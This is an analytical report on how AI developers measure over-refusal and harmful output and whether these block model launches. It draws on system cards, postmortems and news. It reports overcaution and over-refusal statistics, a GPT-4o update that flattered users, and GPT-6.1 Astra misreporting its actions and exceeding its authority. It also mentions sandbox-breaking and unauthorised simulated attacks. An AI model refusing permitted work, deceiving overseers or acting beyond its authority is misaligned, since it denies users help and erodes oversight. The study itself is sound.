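Fable 5's fallback is even harder to see in the card. Its classifiers pass many cybersecurity and biology requests to an older Claude model. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the classifiers and switching mechanism on, but it defines over-refusal as declining to engage with a benign prompt, so an answer from the older model doesn't count. The over-refusal rate could therefore be 0.01% even if the classifiers sent many harmless requests to the older model.

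Anthropic does count classifier blocks in actual use, and it recorded about 55% fewer with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is another comparison with the previous model, with no stated maximum.

Some harm tests have the reverse defect of including no benign tasks, so a higher score could reflect either better judgement or more refusing. In one such test, Anthropic gave its models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a simulated computer. Mythos 5 refused 85.71% of them, while Mythos Preview had refused 93.75%. Anthropic's election test is better balanced, with 300 prompts that break the company's rules and 300 that don't. Opus 4.8 refused one of the benign prompts on the API, and Fable 5 refused none.

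Anthropic has also made its tests harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, from February, introduced higher-difficulty tests of the model's safeguards.

### Uncooperative behaviour in Anthropic's audits

The Fable 5 card's second measure of over-refusal, under the heading "Inappropriate uncooperative behavior", comes from an automated audit. One AI model plays the user in a simulated situation, the model under test responds, and a third model scores the transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic wrote about 1,450 scenarios and had two different models play the user in each, which gave about 2,900 sessions for each model tested.

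The audit defines over-refusal more broadly than the benign-prompt test does. Its definition covers refusing any request that is "not, on balance, likely to cause harm", so it can include giving up halfway through a long task. Under the same heading, the audit also counts a model as uncooperative if it does too much, by ignoring a user's explicit constraints or using tools recklessly.

Mythos 5 over-refused clearly less than Mythos Preview in this audit. It was also less likely than any earlier model Anthropic had tested to refuse legitimate AI safety research, a form of over-refusal the company had tracked for several releases.

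The judge model scores each behaviour from 1 to 10. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend partly on which scenarios it chose, and considers them useful mainly for comparing models. A fixed limit, such as "no launch above 1.5", would therefore not be meaningful. Anthropic could still require that a candidate not score significantly worse than the model it replaces, but it states no such rule.

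### OpenAI's missing half

OpenAI used to publish scores for unsafe replies and over-refusal side by side. In its system cards for o1 (December 2024), GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and o3 (April 2025), an automated grader produced both scores. "Not_unsafe" was the share of replies without unsafe content, and "not_overrefuse" was the share of benign requests that the model answered. A not_overrefuse score of 0.90 would mean an over-refusal rate of 10%. OpenAI set no public minimum for either score.

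In August 2025, OpenAI dropped the refusal figure from its disallowed-content tables, publishing only "not_unsafe" for GPT-5. It kept that format for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 later that year. Outsiders could still see whether those models had become more harmful on OpenAI's tests, but not whether they refused more harmless requests. The best public refusal figure for GPT-5.5 comes from RefusalBench.

OpenAI changed its training at the same time, which makes a refusal score harder to interpret. It had trained earlier models to either comply or refuse based on the request. For GPT-5, it introduced "safe completions", a method that focuses on whether the reply is safe. Training penalised replies that broke the safety rules, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and rewarded other replies for being helpful. If a user asks how to get past a car's immobiliser, a model trained this way might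 explain in general terms how the device works and suggest calling a locksmith, without giving the steps.

A partial answer is often better for the user than a flat refusal. But suppose a model receives 100 benign requests and answers 88 in full, gives only general guidance on ten, and refuses two. Its over-refusal rate is 2% if partial answers count as answers and 12% if they count as refusals. An older model that refused all 12 would have scored 12% under either rule. By counting partial answers as answers, a developer could therefore report a drop from 12% to 2%, even though the ten users who received only general guidance still didn't get what they asked for.

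The harmful-output rate also depends on how strictly partial help is graded. Many of Fable 5.1's bad results on harmful prompts came from replies that declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. In one case, the model would not name a dose for an injection but described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic counted such replies as harmful even when they discouraged drug use, and it calls its grading deliberately conservative.

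A useful test would grade each reply for both safety and usefulness, and set a minimum share of benign requests that must receive a useful answer. OpenAI's "not_overrefuse" score came close to this, but it suited a time when most replies were clearly either answers or refusals.

### Google's development tests and launch thresholds

Google's Gemini model cards include a measure called "unjustified refusals", of how well the model responds to borderline prompts while remaining safe. Google reports the change from an earlier Gemini model instead of a rate. The change shows whether refusals have become more or less of a problem, but not how often the new model refuses. A two-point rise, for example, could be from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 22%.

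Google lists the refusal line among the training and development evaluations, which its engineers run to follow a model's progress. That placement matters more than the line's value because the line is not among the assurance evaluations, which inform decisions about release. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), people outside the development team run the assurance evaluations and keep the prompts secret so that the developers can't train the model to pass.

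Google has launch thresholds for one kind of ordinary harm. It states in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) that the model met the "required launch thresholds" for child safety, which its expert teams had developed. Google doesn't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't check how strict they are or who may waive them. A required threshold is still formally a blocking criterion, and Google mentions nothing similar for unjustified refusals.

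Gemini appears to refuse few requests. On the appliedscientific leaderboard for protein design, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 refuse similarly small shares of benign requests, but Gemini refuses only 3% of borderline requests and 17% of dual-use ones, while Grok refuses 54% and 82%. Google may therefore see little need for a limit on over-refusal, though one protein-design benchmark is not enough to establish this.

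### Meta and xAI

Meta presented fewer refusals as a selling point when it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. It claimed that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. This is evidence that reducing refusals was a training target, but Meta did not suggest that it would have held Llama 4 back if the rate had stayed at 7%.

In its card for Grok 4 (August 2025), xAI reports how often the model answers harmful requests, with and without attempts to trick it. xAI says its policy is to refuse requests that show clear criminal intent without over-refusing controversial questions. It gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, though it could have calculated one from the benign half of its biology and chemistry test.

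| Developer | Published evidence on over-refusal | Limit | Highest level supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rates with error bars, plus audit scores | None stated | 2, tracked against the last model |
| OpenAI | "Not_overrefuse" score in cards up to April 2025 | None stated | 2, tracked against the last model |
| Google | Change in unjustified refusals | None stated | 3, a development measure |
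| Meta | Refusals on political and social topics, Llama 4 | None stated | 3, training target |
| xAI | A policy without a figure | None stated | Below 1 |

The levels describe what the documents support. Anthropic publishes the most and may well train its models against over-refusal as hard as Google or Meta do.

### Whether ordinary harmful output blocks a launch

Several models in Anthropic's 2026 system cards launched even though their harmful-output rates had become worse. If these rates worked as blocking criteria, a model that became clearly worse on them would not launch until the developer had fixed it or someone had signed a waiver.

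Fable 5's weakest results concerned suicide and self-harm. Anthropic had a simulated user talk to the model over several turns and counted the conversations in which it behaved appropriately throughout. On the API, Fable 5 did so in 58% of conversations and Mythos 5 in 54%, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview and 74% for Sonnet 4.6. The error bars are 14 points either way for the two new models, so the drop from Mythos Preview could be due to chance. But Anthropic's experts read the transcripts and judged the model slightly weaker overall. It suggested substitutes for self-harm more often, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, a technique that clinicians dispute. It also applied labels such as depression that the user had not mentioned.

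Anthropic responded before launch by rewriting the claude.ai system prompt. With the new prompt, Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 96% of conversations, compared with 85% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Sonnet 4.6 on the same service. Instructions were less effective at stopping the model from endorsing self-harm as an effective way to cope, and Anthropic left that problem to be considered in future training.

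The prompt also protected only people using claude.ai. Companies that build their own chatbots on the API have to write their own instructions, and Anthropic encouraged them to add comparable safeguards. Anthropic released the API model even though roughly four in ten test conversations about suicide or self-harm had gone wrong at some point.

The published facts don't establish whether Anthropic had a blocking criterion for claude.ai. It may have required a score of, say, 90%, which the candidate reached only with the new prompt. Or it may have set no limit, and the safety team fixed what it could in the time available. The facts do rule out a strict limit on the API model, unless somebody waived it.

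The same reasoning puts bounds on other hidden limits. Fable 5.1 launched with a harmful-output rate of 5.33% on the API, so any limit there must be looser than that, apply only after further safeguards, or allow waivers. Sonnet 5 launched with an over-refusal rate of 1.54% on claude.ai, so any limit there must also be looser or waivable. Both launches are consistent with a 10% limit on either rate, but models that score below 6% on harmful output and 2% on over-refusal would never reach it.

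Fable 5.1 is the stronger case against a limit on ordinary harm because the decline was statistically clear and Anthropic described it openly. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. In longer conversations, Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, violent extremism and biological weapons. Anthropic noted that the claude.ai prompt largely closed these gaps and that the tests excluded the live monitoring it applies to the API in production. The risk to API users was therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

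This defence is reasonable, and it also explains why the harmful-output rate of the model alone doesn't block a launch. Anthropic treats the model as one layer of protection, so if the model becomes worse at refusing, the company can strengthen a prompt or a filter, much as it could loosen a filter that blocks too much.

The decline may have continued in the next release, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to 9 November. In a review titled *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi saw "noticeable slippage" in some of the harmlessness results and found it odd that Anthropic had allowed it. He wasn't worried, since most scores were still very high, and he suspected that the model was often right where the grading rules marked it wrong. If he is correct, a strict limit on harmful output would have delayed a good model because of a bad test, and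 a limit on over-refusal would carry the same risk.

Short of blocking a launch, Anthropic treated harmful output and excessive refusal differently. It rewrote its system prompt to address worse results on self-harm and drug questions, work that had to be finished by launch day, but it only explained the rise in political refusals. This difference in priority may be why people assume that harmful output blocks launches.

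Findings about catastrophic risk had larger consequences. Because of Fable 5's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic built new classifiers, put them on the public version and restricted the other version to vetted partners. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic was unsure how close the model was to its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, and it kept the same biological safeguards. No ordinary harm result in these cards changed who could use a model.

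A catastrophic-risk threshold doesn't automatically stop a launch. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a model that can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. A variant of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored within the range associated with that threshold. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because recent models had come close to the test's maximum score and the test used simulated people. The company launched Mythos 5.1.

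A similar dispute arose over whether Mythos 5.2 met Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. According to thezvi, the company estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and judged that the model had not reached the threshold. He objects that an interval extending past 2 can't support that conclusion. The day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models.

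## What launch reviews and insiders say about blocking criteria

Developers seldom explain in a system card how they decided to launch. OpenAI explained one such decision after it had gone wrong, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). This postmortem covers an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. In it, OpenAI distinguishes between tests that can block a launch and tests that only track progress.

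### How OpenAI reviewed an update

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them into a single candidate and ran several kinds of checks on it. OpenAI doesn't mention over-refusal in its description, so the table's last column is an inference.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update | Where over-refusal might appear |
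|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | Lower usefulness scores |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff | "Slightly off", according to some testers | Refusals that a tester happened to meet |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Among the best candidates, according to later press reporting | Probably nowhere |
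| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming, for the most capable models | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, new kinds of misuse | Not stated | Probably nowhere |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage in a small group of users | Users liked it | Worse ratings, fewer return visits |

OpenAI called only its safety evaluations "blocking evaluations". It was also extending its tests for deception and hallucination (presenting false information as fact), but had used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch directly.

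This supports the common belief that harmful-output tests can stop a launch, at least at OpenAI and for malicious use. But OpenAI didn't publish the scores a candidate needed, say who could waive that requirement or give an example of a launch the tests had stopped. The open questions in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, include the threshold for deployment and who authorised the April release.

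The status of over-refusal also looks less unusual given how OpenAI treated other faults. Hallucination was one of the best-known faults of chatbots, yet OpenAI still mainly tracked it as a metric. The company reserved its blocking tests mostly for malicious misuse and weighed nearly every other fault against the model's improvements.

### Why the update launched

OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

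*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers created many versions of a ChatGPT update and kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions. A version known internally as HH won. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off, and staff opened a Slack channel to discuss its flattery.

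The testers had no measurement to support their doubts, because OpenAI had no launch test for this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy. The update had scored well and trial users liked it, but some experts did not. OpenAI decided to launch it anyway, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so the company changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was also too flattering, but OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding. A candidate model that refuses too much will often have similar gains in its favour.

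### What OpenAI promised to block

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems "such as hallucination, deception, reliability, and personality" as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

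OpenAI's promise would move the four named problems to level 5 on the five-level scale, by judgement. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not tell whether the company had made the promised corrections, because it had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged independent verification.

Over-refusal isn't on the list, but the promise may still cover it, because the words "such as" mark the four problems as examples, and OpenAI added that "other behavioral issues" should block launches too. A model that lectures its users arguably has a personality problem, and one that answers a question one day and refuses it the next is unreliable. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) also read the promise broadly. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, he concluded that OpenAI would now treat problems with model behaviour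 as seriously as other safety issues.

However, OpenAI could easily have named over-refusal. It had published its "not_overrefuse" score only weeks earlier, and it dropped the score a few months later.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also seems to have used "reliability" to mean something other than answering a wider range of questions. In December 2025 he declared a "code red" over competition from Google and others. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) lists speed, reliability and personalisation as his priorities for ChatGPT, and separately mentions a plan to broaden the range of questions it can answer. This is weak evidence about the May promise, because "reliability" in a product memo may just mean that the service stays online.

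OpenAI's later launches are more informative. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, seven months after the promise. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely. Users had complained, and OpenAI responded with a new model about three months after GPT-5.2's launch. By contrast, it had begun withdrawing the flattering update within three days. The slower response to refusals is understandable, because flattery that encourages a user's delusions is more dangerous than an unnecessary refusal, but it is hard to reconcile with a strict rule on refusals.

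OpenAI may have missed the problem before launch. It wrote that faults of tone, relevance and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". In its own example, a user asked for trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, and GPT-5.2 Instant explained at length what it couldn't help with before giving some of the physics. A grader that sorts replies into answers and refusals might well have counted this as an answer.

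The broad reading is therefore possible, but it has little practical support. Someone at OpenAI could cite the promise to argue that a candidate model refuses too often to be launched, but the promise doesn't set a maximum refusal rate or require anyone to measure refusals. Over-refusal therefore belongs at most at level 4, weighed at sign-off.

### User trials as an indirect check

A candidate that refuses too much might fail even without a rule on refusals, because it would do badly in A/B tests. OpenAI's HH version won partly because users came back to it, so a candidate that drove users away should lose. OpenAI would probably choose another version, and nobody outside the company would hear about it.

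Refusals drive some users away. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this effect in two large collections of chat logs covering 15 models. Because language models randomly refuse some prompts and answer nearly identical ones, Kireyev could compare what users did after each response. For about half of the models with precise enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who re-engaged by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other half showed no distinguishable effect. For one of these, refusals appeared to increase engagement because persistent users were retrying the refused request. A company that looked only at usage could mistake these frustrated retries for interest.

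Users may also object to refusals that are correct. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. When participants judged whether a reply was ethically appropriate, the type of reply mattered far more than the user's intent. If trial users react the same way, A/B tests will favour models that refuse less, even if those models refuse too few harmful requests. The tests will also tend to favour vague partial answers over plain refusals, even when neither gives the user what they need.

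Average satisfaction scores can also hide the problem. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), when refusals were rare, participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at 1.23 and with explained ones at 1.91. Yet their average satisfaction across all replies was 3.21 when refusals were rare and explained, compared with 3.38 when there were none, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

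An A/B test that measures how many users return could miss a doubling of wrongful refusals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrongful refusal makes a user 10 percentage points less likely to return, and that a candidate model wrongly refuses 4% of users instead of 2%. The share of users who return falls by 0.2 points. If 60% normally return, the company needs about 940,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but if the candidate's better coding answers raise the return rate by 0.5 points, the test would show a net gain of 0.3 points.

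Suppose the extra refusals affect only chemists, who are one in a thousand users, and the candidate wrongly refuses half of them instead of 5%. The chemists' return rate falls by 4.5 points, but the overall rate falls by only 0.0045 points. To detect that drop, the company would need about 1.9 billion people in each group, more than twice the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025. If it looked at the chemists separately, it would need only about 1,900 chemists in each group. A/B tests can therefore catch over-refusal in a small profession only if the company already suspects a problem and knows which users to examine.

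A/B tests have limitations besides size. They usually compare a candidate with the current model, so a candidate that refuses no more often than its predecessor won't lose because of its refusals, even if both refuse often. If every candidate was trained on the same overcautious data, the test will still pick one of them. The trials OpenAI describes involve ChatGPT users, so they may not show what happens when a laboratory uses the model through its own software.

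OpenAI can also launch a model that many users like less. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less flattering than GPT-4o and handled users in distress better, but some people found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The linked memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. User dissatisfaction put pressure on OpenAI to change the product, but only after the launch.

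### What insiders have said about refusals

The most relevant first-hand account is Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang led model behaviour at OpenAI when it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, and she described a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas". The previous model had refused requests such as making a person in a picture heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. For the new tool, her team allowed hate symbols in educational contexts and let public figures opt out of being depicted, but kept tighter limits for users under 18.

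Jang helped make these decisions, so she was in a position to know whether refusals had threatened the launch. She was also defending a more permissive policy in the week it came out, which gave her a reason to stress the downsides of refusing. She quoted a colleague, Jason Kwon, as saying that "the safest model is the one that refuses everything", but that this isn't what models are for. Even so, she mentioned no maximum refusal rate or delay. In her account, concern about refusals affected what the tool would do at launch, not whether it would launch.

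Jang's team also looked for over-refusal after release. In February 2025 she and a colleague, Laurentia Romaniuk, publicly asked ChatGPT users for examples of unjustified refusals, according to *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasnt changed* (2025), a news story reposted on a blog. They might have asked even if OpenAI had a strict launch test, but the request suggests they didn't expect testing to find every case.

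Sam Altman could have seen any launch decision at OpenAI, but the two product goals reported from him in December 2025 were about keeping ahead of competitors, and neither was a condition for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025) quotes his memo as wanting ChatGPT to "answer a wider range of questions", which could mean fewer refusals or simply more knowledge. A newsletter, Roko's Basilisk, took the memo to include fewer refusals of harmless requests, but the quoted words don't settle this. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, which ranks models by asking users to choose between two replies. A flat refusal of a harmless question would probably lose most of those votes.

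*Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* reproduces a February 2025 note from Google co-founder Sergey Brin to the researchers who build Gemini. Under the heading "No punting" (punting here means avoiding an answer), Brin complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" and said the company needed to trust its users.

Brin's only formal role at Google was his board seat, but he worked on the models, and Nolan reported in 2024 that a Google paper had listed him as a "core contributor" to Gemini. He could therefore have seen how candidate models behaved and talked to the people who trained them, though this doesn't establish that he took part in launch reviews. He was also urging staff to work 60-hour weeks to win a race, so he had reason to exaggerate what was slowing them down.

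If Brin was right about the filters, his note is evidence against a strict limit on refusals at Google, since he was describing products the company had already released. He asked staff to build something different and didn't propose holding back models that refused too much. Google (2026) gives a similarly one-sided account of its launch process, writing that it evaluates "a wide array of risks" before launching a model or product.

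None of these people describes a company blocking a launch because of over-refusal. Their silence is only moderate evidence that it has never happened at OpenAI or Google. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were explaining how ChatGPT had harmed vulnerable users, and had little reason to mention a candidate model rejected for refusing too much. The accounts also don't show what happens at Meta or Anthropic, although Anthropic has publicly defended releasing Fable 5 with safeguards that it knew would block some harmless requests.

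## Launches delayed, withdrawn or shelved, and the error behind each

None of the insiders described refusals stopping a launch, but most of them were writing about other topics. Releases that developers are publicly known to have stopped provide more direct evidence.

| Date | Release | What happened | Stated or reported reason | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemini's images of people | Google paused the feature three weeks after launch | Inaccurate images and excessive caution | Wrong output, with over-refusal second |
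| April 2025 | GPT-4o update | OpenAI withdrew it within days | Flattery | Misaligned behaviour |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | ChatGPT's adult mode | OpenAI delayed it twice, then shelved it | Errors in guessing users' ages; later, effects on users and business priorities | Mostly harm; over-restriction named once |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave it only to selected partners | Risk of cyberattacks | Dangerous capability |
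| June to August 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro | Google missed its launch date and reportedly shelved the model | Weak coding | Too little capability |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI held up some internal work and training, then launched in September | Possible Critical ability in cyberattacks | Dangerous capability |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the October release | Exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions | Misalignment |
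| Disclosed September 2026 | Meta's Muse | Meta delayed it by several months | "Safety and security" | Harm or security, unspecified |

The list leaves out the US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 because that wasn't the developer's decision. Over-refusal appears in only two rows, and both concern product features rather than models.

### Models held back as dangerous or misaligned

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. Instead, it gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic warned that without safeguards, people could use such abilities to exploit flaws in the world's most important software. It also said its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required the restriction, so the hold was a judgement at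 sign-off (level 4 of the five) rather than the result of a blocking criterion.

Anthropic's condition for a wider release at first concerned only dangerous outputs. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company said it needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and planned to try them first on a less risky Opus model. A later update on Glasswing comes closer to giving over-refusal as a reason for the delay. In it, Anthropic said that cybersecurity has both helpful and destructive uses, so it was hard to make safeguards "both strong and precise enough". An imprecise safeguard blocks legitimate security work, which is over-refusal. Anthropic might have launched sooner by blocking every question about computer security, so part of the wait may have gone into avoiding false positives.

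Anthropic, however, treated strong classifiers as a condition of releasing Fable 5 and their precision as something it could improve later. It released the model in June, less than three months after restricting Mythos Preview, with classifiers that passed risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called these settings "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that they would also catch some legitimate scientific and security work. She expected that to happen less often as testing continued after launch.

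OpenAI's hold on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 was over the same kind of danger. The company couldn't rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, so it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It also paused some training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The public rollout began on 3 September. The holds mainly affected training and internal use, and it isn't clear how much they delayed the launch.

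OpenAI shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

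According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. Laziness isn't quite over-refusal, but the two overlap, and Anthropic's automated audit can count giving up halfway through a long task as over-refusal. OpenAI had therefore made progress on a fault close to over-refusal, but it held the model back for carrying on without permission. Jain described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off. Training a model to persist may also make it more likely to continue when it should stop and ask.

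After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch. It has now held back a model partly for deception, so the promise had some effect. But OpenAI hasn't published the bar that Jain mentioned, and outsiders can't tell whether the company set it before the tests. It is also unclear how the bar applied to the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did launch. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

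Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on 15 September 2026 that the company had delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Muse as a model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad* (2026) calls it Meta's personal AI agent, so the delay may have affected a product and not the underlying model. Zuckerberg's post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), mentions no test result or limit. He did write that people won't want agents that "don't do what they ask", which would cover an agent that refuses too much. But he was explaining why labs have a commercial reason to align their models, and the reason he gave for the delay was safety and security.

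Anthropic and OpenAI held models back because they were worried about large-scale cyberattacks or about models acting without permission. Meta didn't specify its concerns. None of these developers attributed its hold to an ordinary harmful-output rate, such as the share of questions about illegal drugs that a model answers badly.

### A model held back for weak performance

Google announced in May 2026 that it would launch Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but the model was still unavailable in July. Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, attributed the delay to the model's poor coding performance, and nobody suggested that the model was dangerous. Google had added more programming examples to the training data in late June, but the model improved less than expected, and the company reportedly restarted its training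 process.

In August the analysis firm SemiAnalysis suggested that Google might have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google hadn't confirmed this.

Business Today links the delay to a fall of about 4% in the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, on 16 July. If the reports are right, Google delayed its flagship because it wasn't useful enough, so a developer will sometimes stop a launch for reasons unrelated to safety. Over-refusal could also stop a launch by making a model less useful. A model that refused a tenth of the tasks in a coding test would lose a tenth of the marks, assuming it would otherwise have completed them, and news reports would probably describe the result as weak performance.

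Excessive refusal could block a launch, but this has not been established for Gemini 3.5 Pro. The reports mention no refusals, and Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro refused few requests in the protein-design tests.

### Gemini's images of people

Google's pause of Gemini's images of people in February 2024 is the clearest case of a developer citing over-refusal when explaining a withdrawal. Google had added image generation, including images of people, to the Gemini app about three weeks earlier. Users began sharing historically inaccurate images that often left out white people, and Google paused all images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

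Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the decision the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) and named two faults. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. For example, Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that Gemini refused prompts that specifically asked for white people.

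The refusals were probably a minor cause of the pause. Raghavan wrote that Google had stopped the feature while it worked on accuracy, and the pictures that went viral were the inaccurate ones. Turning off images of people also meant refusing every request for one, which suggests that refusals weren't Google's main concern and that it thought some of the pictures were worse than no picture at all.

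Google would very likely have paused Gemini's image feature over the inaccurate pictures alone, but very likely not over the refusals alone. The refusals could have mattered more because they were selective, and Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse images of any particular group. But if Gemini drew a Black teacher and refused to draw a white one, the objection would be to discrimination. It would apply even if the overall refusal rate were tiny, and refusing both requests would end the unequal treatment.

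Google turned off a feature of a tool it had already released, so it didn't block a model's launch. It had built the tool on an image model called Imagen 2, and it left the rest of the Gemini app running. Raghavan cited no limit that the tool had exceeded. He promised extensive testing before Google turned the feature back on. That testing may have included checks for unnecessary refusals, but he named no pass mark.

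### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's plan for an adult mode was an attempt to reduce refusals. Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults, starting that December. To identify adults, OpenAI was building a system to predict users' ages. The company told Fortune (2025) that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version when a user's age was uncertain, and that adults would have ways to prove their age.

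The system could mistake a minor for an adult and expose them to sexual content, or mistake an adult for a minor and restrict them as it would a child. The second mistake is a form of over-refusal.

OpenAI's stated reason for postponing ChatGPT's adult mode included the risk of wrongly restricting adults. On 11 December 2025 Fidji Simo, its head of applications, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports her as saying that the company was still working to identify teenagers and not misidentify adults. *ChatGPT's 'adult mode' is expected to debut in Q1 2026*, a repost of a story from The Verge, adds that OpenAI wanted to get this right before introducing the adult features. No other case comes closer to a launch delayed by over-refusal.

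The need to avoid mistaking adults for minors may have been a substantial part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI could have kept out nearly all minors by demanding proof of age from everyone, but that would also have shut out adults who wouldn't provide it. A system that has to recognise most adults automatically is harder to build, because any change that makes it stricter with minors also makes it stricter with adults.

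OpenAI's next step weakens the case. It rolled out age prediction worldwide before adult mode was ready, while the system was still mistaking adults for teens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen version. A firm limit on how many adults the system could misjudge would have stopped this release first, because age prediction put new restrictions on adults who had previously used ChatGPT without them.

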